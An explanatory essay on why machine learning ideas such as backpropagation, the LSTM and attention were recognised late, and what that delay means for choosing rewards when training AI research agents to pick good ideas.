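# Delayed recognition of machine learning ideas and the training of research agents

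## What does credit assignment have to do with recognising research ideas?

Some ideas that machine learning now depends on drew little interest for years after publication. Backpropagation, the procedure by which nearly all neural networks learn from their errors, took more than a decade to come into wide use, and the LSTM, a network with a built-in memory, was also adopted slowly. Other results were praised at once but later failed to hold up. These delays and misjudgements used to concern mainly historians and people who study citations, but they now concern engineers too. Several groups are training AI systems to do research, and to train a system to pick good ideas, they need some measure of which ideas were good.

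Suppose that in October 2026 an AI system proposes a new way for a neural network to store what it has read, and its developer publishes the proposal. The method brings no improvement on the computers of the day. In 2031 a university group tries it on much larger machines and finds a clear improvement, but few people read the published result. By 2036 every leading model uses the method, along with better chips, new training data and some forty other changes that did not exist in 2026. The developer now wants to reward the system for its proposal, but it has learned that the idea mattered only ten years later, long after retiring the system, and no measurement from 2036 shows directly how much of the improvement came from this idea.

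Computer scientists call the general problem credit assignment: working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome.

### Rewards, policies and credit

The credit assignment problem is most familiar from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. A program, called the agent, takes actions that change the state of its environment. After an action, the agent may receive a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to try actions and see what rewards follow.

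Learning from rewards would be fairly easy if every action earned its own reward immediately. In chess, however, a player makes dozens of moves and gets one result. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked how a learning machine should divide the credit for a success among the vast number of internal decisions that led to it. Giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and Minsky thought that machines of that sort could not solve much. His example of failure was Friedberg's program, which tried to learn to write very short computer programs. Whenever one of them worked, each instruction in it got some credit. The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg's scheme credited instructions individually, but a program works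 because groups of instructions do something together.

Minsky's remedy was to reward partial goals along the way and to start the machine on easy problems, and much of the field still works like this. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question and find that they agree in wording but share no mathematical definition of credit. They also point out that feedback in most real decision problems is late and noisy and carries little information about causes, so a learner can hardly tell a lucky outcome from the result of a good decision.

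In a neural network, credit is assigned to parts of the system rather than to moments in time. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes the problem as finding which modifiable components of a learning system are responsible for its success or failure. Backpropagation does this by computing how much each connection contributed to an error. It is the field's main method for assigning credit, yet it received little recognition for years.

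Today's agents, which run on large language models, still face this problem. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated world that has to pick out a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. The value of the early step depends entirely on whether the agent carries out the later ones. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) covers longer tasks, in which an agent called Faraday repeats published studies and a judge divides credit among the turns of each attempt. Most of the credit goes to the early and middle turns, where Faraday usually makes the decisions that the rest of the attempt depends on, and turns in which it hands a job to its coding tool receive more weight than others. Both systems produce something to score at the end of the run, whereas the memory method of 2026 would give its developer nothing to score for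 years.

### Choosing an idea as an action

Research fits these terms fairly well. Choosing an idea to pursue is the action, the idea's later usefulness is the reward, and a researcher's habits of choosing are the policy. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay that finds the same problem in biology, ethics and the theory of knowledge, also connects it to research, because building good theories involves identifying which concepts were responsible for past successes and failures.

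A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs or interprets research with some independence. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents now go through complete research workflows, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers. To choose well, they would need research taste, the skill of telling which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of this skill in AI models, also counts the ability to draw the right conclusions from results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. A system could have a great deal of the taste that *TasteVal* measures and still have little ability to judge or propose ideas with that potential.

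People learn research taste slowly, for the reason Minsky's problem suggests. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, observes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. He suggests listing ideas and having a respected mentor rate each from one to ten. The ratings are worse feedback than a real test, but a researcher can get far more of them.

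A mentor's rating used in this way is a proxy reward, an early measure that stands in for the later outcome we care about. It is useful only to the extent that it predicts that outcome. Olah reprints a reply from Christian Szegedy, another machine learning researcher, who thought that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but also warns of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good advice and failed seldom write about it.

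No mentor can rate the millions of ideas that a training run may produce, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs so that the other model can learn from the scores. In the usual method for chatbots, as Tong and colleagues describe it, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. For research ideas, the preferences can come from experts or from citation counts, which Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, call a "noisy but scalable proxy" for the uptake of a paper by other scholars. The resulting model scores an idea in seconds because it predicts the outcome, but the outcome itself takes as long as before.

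### Truth, usefulness, recognition and authors' credit

A reward for good ideas requires a definition of "good". The word can mean at least four things, and the invented memory method is judged differently under each.

A claim about a method is true if the method does what its authors say it does under the conditions they state. If they claimed that it helps very large networks, that was as true in 2026 as in 2036, though nobody could check it in 2026.

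Whether a research idea is useful depends on when it is judged. A method could be useless on the machines of 2026, very useful in 2036, and replaced by something better by 2045. Rewarding an agent for useful ideas therefore means choosing a year, even if the choice is left implicit.

An idea is recognised when the research community widely agrees that it matters. The recognition lag is the time between publication and that agreement, here the ten years from 2026 to 2036. The lag had two causes. Until 2031, nobody owned a computer that could produce the evidence. From 2031 to 2036, the evidence was in print but the community did not respond to it. An agent that reads every paper, or reruns the experiment itself, might have saved those last five years. It could have done little about the first five, unless a test needing less computing power would have given the same answer.

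Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, has fought for years over the credit that authors receive. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), he insists that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and that whoever popularises it should get credit only for popularising it. The distinction is sound, though he had a stake in the question. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he calls machine learning "the science of credit assignment" and adds that historians also face Minsky's credit assignment problem when they ask which people and ideas shaped a civilisation.

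A research agent has to learn which choices to repeat, so who deserves the prize hardly matters for training it. But the credit authors receive still affects the training data. If everyone in 2036 cites the university group of 2031 and nobody cites the original proposal, a reward model trained on citation counts will score the proposal as a failure, even though its idea was true, eventually became useful, and was widely recognised by 2036.

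### Three obstacles to a usable reward

According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), the outcome of speculative work is delayed by years or decades, and discoveries can go unused in the literature until another advance or a new instrument makes them useful. The paper considers issuing certificates for the ideas of AI scientists and paying for them once their impact is known. This accounts for the delay but requires an objective way to measure an idea's impact, and the paper concedes that the lack of clear criteria may be an obstacle. Delay also makes it harder for a learner to assign credit, because other causes have more time to affect the outcome.

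Some research ideas that get good reviews, expert approval or promising experimental results in their first months later fail, and some that do badly at first turn out to matter. Rewarding an agent based on these early assessments is the obvious way to get around the delay in recognition, but it would train the agent to come up with ideas that do well early. How much this hurts depends on how often early and later assessments differ, and the history of the field offers some data on that.

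Credit is hard to assign when many ideas contribute to one success. A large AI model of 2036 works because of all its forty-one improvements, some of which may do nothing without the others, much like the instructions in Friedberg's programs. The natural standard is counterfactual credit, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the idea. Engineers can sometimes estimate part of this by removing one component and retraining the model, but they cannot rerun the decade to see whether someone else would have found the idea. If a rival laboratory would have found the same method in 2027, the 2026 proposal brought it forward by at most one year, however much the method improved the finished model.

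### The dispute over shorter feedback

It seems to follow that these obstacles limit how fast AI systems can learn research taste, however fast they write code or run experiments. Several recent works support some version of this claim, which still needs testing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that AI self-improvement might stall unless feedback and evaluation grow as fast as the systems do, which it calls an unsolved problem. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a sceptical view that research taste and problem selection are the capabilities current systems lack. *Research is exploration*, an online comment, argues that taste comes from experience of experiments and loses value as the known frontier moves, because old rules of thumb fit new questions less well. On that view, a lesson learned in 2036 about a choice made in 2026 would already be partly out of date.

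The opposing claim is that shorter-term feedback is enough. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that humans are still better at choosing problems and that today's training methods may never give models this ability. But it argues that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas on the order of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If so, most of the taste a laboratory needs concerns the next step, and researchers soon learn whether that step worked. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done instead. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The moments were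 picked because the human choice had room for improvement, and another copy of Claude was the judge. The rise between the two models is therefore more informative than either figure, which is weak evidence of whether humans or models have better judgement overall.

Training results also provide evidence. In *Scientist World* (2026), a model learned to propose ideas, first by imitating 1,000 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that had already been carried out and scored. A single fixed model then carried out its proposals on ten papers held out of training, so that only the source of the ideas varied. The median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning, about level with ideas from leading models. This training did not have to wait for a research community to judge the ideas. Tong and colleagues avoid the wait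 by learning from the citations of papers already published. Old papers have had years to gather citations, and a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of them at once.

Both results are real progress on the outcomes they measure. But an experiment that ends this week cannot show whether an idea will matter in 2036, and old papers show what mattered under the conditions of their own time. The disagreement is about whether skill at predicting quick outcomes carries over to slow ones, and why the slow ones took so long. An agent with a modest computing budget could have discovered the memory method's value in an afternoon in 2026 if the method was ignored for ten years despite good evidence, but not if producing that evidence required the machines of 2031.

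## Why did backpropagation take so long to be taken up?

A Finnish student described an efficient, general form of backpropagation in 1970, but hardly anyone working on neural networks used it until 1986. It took another 26 years for image recognition researchers to widely adopt networks trained this way. The first delay happened mostly because people didn't run experiments that were feasible at the time. The second had more to do with hardware. Several of the method's inventors were not thinking about neural networks, and a small example makes it easier to see what each of them had worked out.

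### Two weights and one backward pass

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying by numbers called weights and adding the results. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the right answer. This requires each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly.

Suppose a network has an input of 1 and two weights, 0.5 and 2. The first weight gives a hidden value h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second gives the output y = 2h = 1. If the target is 2, the loss (y − 2)²/2 is 0.5.

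Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back. The loss changes with the output y at a rate of y − 2 = −1, so raising y slightly would reduce the loss. The output is the second weight times h, so the gradient for the second weight is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The first weight affects the loss only through h. The loss changes with h at a rate of −1 × 2 = −2, and h changes with the first weight at a rate equal to the input, so the gradient for the first weight is −2 × 1 = −2. Both weights should increase, the first by four times as much. If each increases by a tenth of the size of its gradient, they become 0.7 and 2.05, the output rises to 1.435, and the loss falls to about 0.16.

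The obvious alternative is to change each weight slightly and measure how the loss changes. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 and running the network again gives a loss of 0.4802, which implies a gradient of −1.98, close to the true value. But this takes one extra run per weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs before making a single adjustment. A backward pass computes every gradient in one pass by reusing intermediate results. The calculation above used the −1 at the output for both weights, and in a larger network it would use the −2 at h for every weight leading into h.

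Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that people commonly expected a function of n variables and its gradient to take n + 1 times as much computation as the function alone, when the usual ratio was about 1.5. The exact ratio depends on what one counts, but it does not grow with the number of weights. Reverse mode does need extra memory, because the computer must keep values like h until the backward pass needs them, and early machines had very little memory.

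The method also needs every step to have a usable slope. Many early artificial neurons were switches whose output jumped from one value to another at a threshold. The slope of that output is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, so backpropagation has no usable signal to pass back. It became possible for such networks only when somebody replaced the switch with a smooth curve.

### What each inventor had

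Control engineers around 1960 wanted to find the best sequence of settings for a system that changes over time. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 did this by working backwards, stage by stage, from the error at the end. Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962, using only the chain rule, the calculus rule for multiplying rates of change along a chain. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, points out that these methods did not explicitly address connections that skip a stage, or the computation that could be saved when most connections are missing. He allows that such refinements may have seemed obvious to the researchers who developed the methods.

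Seppo Linnainmaa, the Finnish student, was studying rounding errors. A computer rounds its numbers at every step of a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each error would change the result. If the computer in the example had stored h as 0.501 instead of 0.5, the loss would have shifted by about −2 × 0.001, and backpropagation needs that same −2 to train the first weight. Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis gave an efficient way to calculate all these sensitivities, with computer code, for any calculation built from simple differentiable steps. The thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks, and he first published some of its results in English in 1976. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

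Others found the same method while working on chemical plants, electronic circuits and compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of computation as the function itself. The famous neural network paper had been published months earlier. Neural network researchers and people in other fields were slow to learn of each other's work on the method.

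Paul Werbos connected backpropagation to neural networks. In his 1974 Harvard thesis, he presented the method mainly as a forecasting tool, with what Schmidhuber calls a preliminary discussion of neural networks in one subsection. Schmidhuber dates Werbos's first real application of it to neural networks to 1981 in an earlier account and to 1982 in his later history. David Parker rediscovered the method in 1982 and issued a report on it at MIT in 1985, the same year Yann LeCun published a similar scheme. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, also derived it in 1982. He wrote it up with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in a September 1985 report and then in *Nature* in October 1986.

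### Werbos's search for a patron

Werbos described his difficulties in a 1993 interview. Around 1971 he proposed the method as a course project at Harvard, but his teachers doubted it would work and asked him to prove some theorems first. When he wanted to write his thesis on it, his committee told him to find a patron. He tried Marvin Minsky, who, as Werbos remembered it, objected that nobody would believe in smooth neurons because everybody knew a neuron either fires or does not. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain, told him the work must be either wrong or already done. Werbos then cut the idea down to its essentials, and the committee decided it was correct but too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He got the degree by applying the method to a model of nationalism for the political scientist Karl Deutsch. When he mentioned the method in a 1978 article, the appendix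 explaining it did not fit the page limit.

Most of this account relies on Werbos's own memory, and he has a claim to defend. However, Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, has supported one episode. Werbos gave him a copy of the thesis in 1975, and Kanal later admitted that it had disappeared under the other papers on his desk. He wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned neural networks instead of the behavioral sciences. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) confirms that the work stayed "almost unknown in the scientific community".

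The committee's two complaints were compatible. The mathematics was simple, but nobody yet knew whether it would train a useful neural network, and a forecast of nationalism was little evidence either way.

### What the 1986 experiments showed

The main worry was about local minima. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it can get stuck where no small step helps, even if the loss is much lower elsewhere. This can't happen in a network with linear responses and no hidden units (units between input and output), because its loss surface is shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum. Adding hidden units removes that guarantee. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) described its main theoretical contribution as an efficient way of computing the derivatives, and its main empirical contribution as showing that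 the "apparently fatal problem of local minima" did not matter in a wide variety of tasks.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) is the better-known account. It describes a network that learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any information about this, so a network without hidden units cannot do it. The network in the paper had two hidden units and learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. For each hidden unit, the weights on the two sides of the centre were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical row could cancel out.

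Another network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Each fact linked a person to a relative through a relationship such as "has aunt". After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who belonged to which generation. Yet one hidden unit came to represent a person's generation, another their branch of the family, and a third whether they were English or Italian. Most of the hidden units did not depend on nationality, which allowed the network to apply what it learned from one family to the other.

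Four held-out facts make a very small test, and these were toy problems. Rumelhart and colleagues could report only from experience that their networks very rarely got stuck in local minima, and then only when they had barely enough connections for the task. Still, Werbos's thesis had lacked evidence of this kind. Its novelty is open to dispute. Schmidhuber says that Shun-ichi Amari and a student trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers in the late 1960s, using a less efficient form of gradient descent, and that this network also learned internal representations. But he accepts that the 1980s experiments showed that backpropagation could produce useful internal representations.

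Rumelhart and Hinton, who published on backpropagation in 1986, had needed persuading themselves. In interviews in 1995, they recalled that Hinton's first reaction in 1982 was to explain why the method would fail, partly because of local minima. Rumelhart prepared slides on backpropagation for a meeting in 1983 but decided at the last minute to talk about something else. Hinton spent more than a year on the Boltzmann machine, a rival kind of network whose theory he found more beautiful, before its failures led him back to backpropagation. None of his students would program it for him, so he did it himself in a weekend. His first test passed eight inputs through three hidden units. He concluded that the method was not much good because the hidden units did not show the neat binary code he expected, but then he noticed that the error was zero.

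### From 1986 to 2012

After 1986, people working on neural networks adopted backpropagation quickly. By mid-1987 it was the most popular way to train networks with several layers, and Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, soon described it as the most widely used tool in the field. But the networks were small, which Widrow and Lehr blamed on slow computers. They listed uses in detecting undersea mines and explosives at airports, and noted that networks with fewer than 150 units had handled some surprisingly difficult problems.

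The rest of machine learning remained unconvinced. Schmidhuber observes that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines and other statistical methods, because many of the successful applications of the time used them. Networks with many layers were hard to train, partly because the error signal tended to fade as it passed back through the layers. Before 2010, many researchers thought that such networks needed unsupervised pre-training, in which the network first learns the regularities of its data without being given any right answers. In the Serious Science lecture *Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber says Hinton remarked around 2007 that nobody in their right mind would train a deep network by plain backpropagation. Schmidhuber is a rival of Hinton's, but if his report is accurate, one of backpropagation's champions doubted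 its most important use 21 years after the *Nature* paper.

In 2010 Dan Cireșan, working in Schmidhuber's group, trained deep networks by plain backpropagation on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. He set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. In 2011 the group's DanNet won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs. On 30 September 2012 AlexNet, a similar network from Hinton's group in Toronto, won the ImageNet contest for classifying photographs, and interest spread far beyond specialists. Schmidhuber's account of these events gives his own team the leading part, but the dates and winners of the contests are known.

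AlexNet's success in 2012 depended on GPUs, a large collection of labelled photographs and a convolutional design, as well as on backpropagation. A convolutional design detects the same small patterns all over an image, and goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1979. There would have been no way to train that network without backpropagation, but the experiment would also have been impractical without GPUs.

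### How long was the lag?

The recognition lag of backpropagation can be 4 years or 40, depending on which two dates one chooses.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | *Nature* paper, 1986 | 16 |
| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | *Nature* paper, 1986 | 12 |
| Werbos's neural network application in print, 1982 | *Nature* paper, 1986 | 4 |
| *Nature* paper, 1986 | AlexNet's win, 2012 | 26 |
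| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | Cireșan's GPU result, 2010 | 40 |

Measuring the delay from 1970 means treating a method for tracing rounding errors as the same idea as a method for training neural networks. They are mathematically the same, but someone still had to see the connection. Measuring from 1982 means assuming that the idea became available only when Werbos published it for neural networks, even though anyone could have requested a thesis on it for the previous eight years. The length of the delay also depends on the end date. Neural network researchers agreed by the late 1980s that backpropagation was important, but most people in computer vision did not agree until after 2012. Schmidhuber counts four decades because he is asking when people accepted the method for training deep networks. If the question is when neural network researchers took it up, the delay ended in 1986 or 1987.

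The date on which a research agent's work is judged can change whether it is rewarded. If work were judged five years after publication, Linnainmaa's thesis would have failed in 1975 and Werbos's in 1979. The idea in Werbos's 1982 paper would have passed in 1987, but the paper would probably have had too few citations to pass. The *Nature* article lists only four references: books on earlier networks by Frank Rosenblatt and by Minsky and Papert, LeCun's 1985 paper, and a longer chapter by the article's own authors. The text also credits Parker, but it mentions neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos.

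### Who deserves the credit?

Schmidhuber argues that Linnainmaa published the method first, that Werbos first proposed it for neural networks, and that researchers who republished it in the 1980s failed to cite them even in later surveys. He rejects the common objection that backpropagation is only Leibniz's chain rule of 1676, arguing that there are many inefficient ways to apply that rule to a large network and that backpropagation is the efficient one. Werbos also complained, in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (Werbos, 1988), that many researchers equated backpropagation with the narrower rule in Rumelhart's book, when he himself had developed a more general version in 1974.

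The reply is that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made a contribution of their own by formulating the method as a way for networks to learn their own representations, showing that it worked, and explaining it well enough for it to spread. Widrow and Lehr credit Werbos with the earlier discovery, but say that the three finally made it widely known, largely because of their clear framework. Rumelhart said in 1995 that he had known of no precursors, that he and his colleagues should perhaps have searched harder, and that others had found the method without doing much with it. Even Schmidhuber grants that their 1986 paper did much to popularise backpropagation among neural network researchers.

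Schmidhuber is right about priority, and later surveys should have included Linnainmaa and Werbos. But "popularise" understates the contribution of the 1986 paper. Linnainmaa had shown how to compute a gradient, but not that following it would lead a network to useful hidden features, and nobody could have derived that from his thesis.

Linnainmaa and Rumelhart's group both get less credit if it depends on what would have happened without their work. If Linnainmaa had never written his thesis, the neural network papers of 1985 and 1986 would probably have been much the same, since their authors did not know of it. Without Rumelhart's group, someone else would probably have demonstrated backpropagation within a few years, since Parker and LeCun had the method by 1985.

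### What could an evaluator have known in 1975?

A capable reviewer assessing the method for a funding body in 1975, with both theses and a translator for the Finnish, could have checked the derivation and counted the operations. This would have shown that the method was correct and needed little computation. The need for such a method was also known. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train networks of on-off neurons with more than one adjustable layer, failed, and moved to signal processing.

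Settling the question of local minima required experiments. In 1991, Minsky still thought Werbos's idea was impractical because it learned slowly and would get stuck, and he added that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. The earlier cost would have ruled out large experiments, but not the small ones that changed minds in 1986. The symmetry network had 17 adjustable numbers and processed about 91,000 examples during training. This required roughly ten or twenty million arithmetic operations, which would have taken minutes on a large computer of the early 1970s. The family tree network, with nearly 600 connections, might have taken an hour or two. These figures cover only the successful runs, and finding settings that work usually takes many failed ones. In 1975 a student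 had to beg for computer time, whereas Hinton could try the method over a weekend.

A sensible reviewer would therefore have funded the experiment and waited for the result before judging the method. Good judgement alone might well have given the wrong answer, since Hinton, who knew as much about such networks as anyone, heard the idea in 1982 and preferred the Boltzmann machine. A successful experiment would have justified the interest that the method attracted in 1986, but it could not have shown that the same method would take over computer vision 37 years later, using chips not yet designed and photographs not yet collected.

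## Why were LSTMs and attention recognised at different speeds?

The fading error signal that made deep networks hard to train in the 1990s did most harm in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed some of their own output back in at the next step. The LSTM solved that problem on artificial tests in 1997 but did not win public contests until 2009. Attention, which lets a network draw directly on any part of its input, appeared in September 2014 and was running in Google Translate two years later. The LSTM needed faster computers and two further inventions, whereas attention fitted into existing translation systems. Even so, nobody showed until 2017 that a leading translation system could do without recurrence.

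### How an error signal vanishes

To train a recurrent network by backpropagation, programmers unfold it in time, so that each step of the sequence becomes a layer. Schmidhuber's lecture *Long Short-Term Memory* explains that a speech recogniser receives about 100 measurements a second. Linking one sound to another a second earlier therefore means sending an error signal back through about 100 layers.

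Every layer multiplies the signal by some number. If that number is 0.9, 100 layers shrink a signal of 1 to about 0.00003, and the network learns almost nothing about the earlier sound. If it is 1.1, the signal grows to nearly 14,000 and the weights change erratically.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, worked this out in his diploma thesis. *Five Months in Munich*, a commentary by akmaier, gives the submission date as 15 June 1991. The multiplier at each layer is a weight times the slope of the neuron's response. Many neurons of the time had an S-shaped response whose slope never exceeds 0.25, so with a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten layers.

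Neither larger weights nor larger learning steps solve the problem. A weight above 4 could in principle bring the multiplier up to 1, but large weights push the neuron towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Larger learning steps amplify the signals from recent and distant events alike, so the recent ones still dominate. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis in 1994, so the problem itself did not stay obscure for long.

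### A cell that keeps its number

In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) started from the fact that a signal neither shrinks nor grows only when it is multiplied by exactly 1. A neuron connected to itself has that multiplier at every value only if its response is linear and the slope of the response times the connection's weight equals 1. They set both the slope and the weight to 1. The neuron then keeps its value, and an error signal travels back through it unchanged for any number of steps.

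On its own this neuron is of little use, because it also needs connections to the rest of the network. The same incoming weight has to let an important item in and keep later, irrelevant items out, and training pulls it both ways. The outgoing weight has to deliver the stored number when the network needs it, without letting it disturb other neurons the rest of the time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added two gates, extra neurons whose outputs run from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Leaving out two functions that keep the numbers within a fixed range, the resulting memory cell follows two rules:

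*new store = old store + input gate × new input*

*output = output gate × store*

Suppose the first symbol of a sequence determines the right answer 100 steps later. The input gate opens once and writes 0.8 into the cell. The gate then stays almost shut, so the cell still holds about 0.8 when the output gate opens at the end. If the answer is wrong, the error signal goes back through the cell with a multiplier of 1 at every step. Only the gates and the range-limiting functions rescale the signal, as it enters and leaves the cell. Training also adjusts the gates' weights, so the network learns when to write to the cell and when to read from it.

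Hochreiter and Schmidhuber guaranteed the constant path by cutting off any error signal that leaked out of a cell into the network's past. A few experiments with the full calculation gave no better results, because the leaked signals vanished quickly anyway.

### The evidence of 1996 and 1997

In one of their tests, which was much like the example above, a network read a string of symbols and had to predict the last one, which always matched the first. With a delay of four steps, an established training method succeeded in at most 78% of attempts, and with ten steps it never succeeded. With 100 steps, the LSTM solved the task every time, after about 5,000 sequences on average, while two standard methods still failed after five million. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's solved it a third of the time by exploiting the predictable symbols in between, but failed when random symbols replaced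 them. In the hardest version, the LSTM handled delays of 1,000 steps filled with random symbols.

These were all artificial tasks, and the networks had between 93 and about 10,500 weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left speech, music and time series prediction to future work. They also wrote that their method would not easily learn to compare two widely separated inputs when knowing only one of them does not help.

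The LSTM's inventors had themselves given readers some reason to discount success on invented tasks. *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) showed that some of the problems used to promote rival methods were so easy that repeatedly setting a network's weights at random until it worked solved them faster than those methods did. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed most of their own tests so that random guessing would fail. This made the tests fairer, but it could not show how the LSTM would handle recorded speech.

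Peer review caused little of the delay. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, dates the LSTM's "first failure to pass peer review" to 1995, and in the 1997 paper Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thank anonymous referees for suggestions that improved the 1995 version. But NIPS accepted work on the LSTM in 1996, and *Neural Computation* published the full account in 1997. The rejection delayed publication by two years at most, and recognition took another twelve, from the journal paper to the contests of 2009.

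### The LSTM that people adopted

The 1997 design had a weakness that its tests largely hid. A cell could only add to its store, and the experimenters reset every cell to zero at the end of each sequence. Continuous speech has no such convenient endings, and a cell whose inputs were mostly positive would drift to ever larger values. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew about the drift and suggested starting training with the input gate nearly shut. In 1999 and 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins dealt with it more thoroughly by adding a forget gate:

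*new store = forget gate × old store + input gate × new input*

The cell works like the 1997 version when the forget gate is at 1, and erases its previous contents when the gate is at 0. The gate also means that the error signal can vanish again, as it does in an ordinary network. If the gate stays at 0.9 for 100 steps, the signal in the cell shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, although training can move the gate close to 1 when the cell needs to keep information. Schmidhuber describes this version as the one everybody uses, so the LSTM that became famous dates, strictly speaking, from 2000.

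Speech and handwriting recognition needed another invention. One second of speech gives about 100 measurements but perhaps a dozen letters, and to train a network, somebody would have had to mark which measurements belonged to which letter. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method for training a network with only recordings and their transcripts. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the letters with the recording.

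Results on real data had already begun to appear. Schmidhuber lists a first successful application to speech in 2004, speech recognition with CTC in 2007, and wins in three handwriting contests (French, Farsi and Arabic) in 2009. According to the encyclopedia article *Long short-term memory*, a network built largely from LSTMs achieved a record low error rate of 17.7% in 2013 on TIMIT, a standard test of recognising the basic sounds of speech. Google used LSTMs for speech recognition on Android phones from 2015 and in Google Translate from 2016. Van Houdt, Mosquera and Nápoles report in *A Review on the Long Short-Term Memory Model* (2020) that Facebook was making more than four billion LSTM-based translations a day by 2017.

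Much of this chronology comes from Schmidhuber, who concedes in his history of the field that writing about his own team's work seems to imply a conflict of interest. His explanation of the delay is harder to test than his dates. He estimates that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, which would make it about 250 times cheaper in 2009 than in 1997. But he also writes that the LSTM's success in the early 2000s at learning formal languages, which older statistical models could not learn, "took a while to sink in". By his account, then, the community lacked the computing power to produce more evidence and was also slow to respond to some of the evidence it already had.

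Citation counts reflect recognition late and imprecisely. *Science's Golden Oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025) describes an analysis for *Nature* of the works cited most by papers published in 2023. The 1997 LSTM paper came tenth across all of science, with between 2,394 and 12,355 citations, depending on the database. A fivefold difference between databases for one paper in one year would make these counts an unreliable basis for a reward. The ranking also came after other designs had replaced the LSTM in leading language systems, though Van Noorden notes that it remains popular for some kinds of data because it is efficient.

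### Attention as a weighted average

Neural translation systems in early 2014 used one recurrent network to read a sentence and another to write the translation. The second network received the sentence only as a single list of numbers, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their system kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the source sentence and computed a new weighted average of those lists before writing each word of the translation.

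Call the lists h₁ to hₙ. A small network gives each one a score, e₁ to eₙ, for its relevance to the next word. A step known as softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weights give the average, c:

*aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))*

*c = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ*

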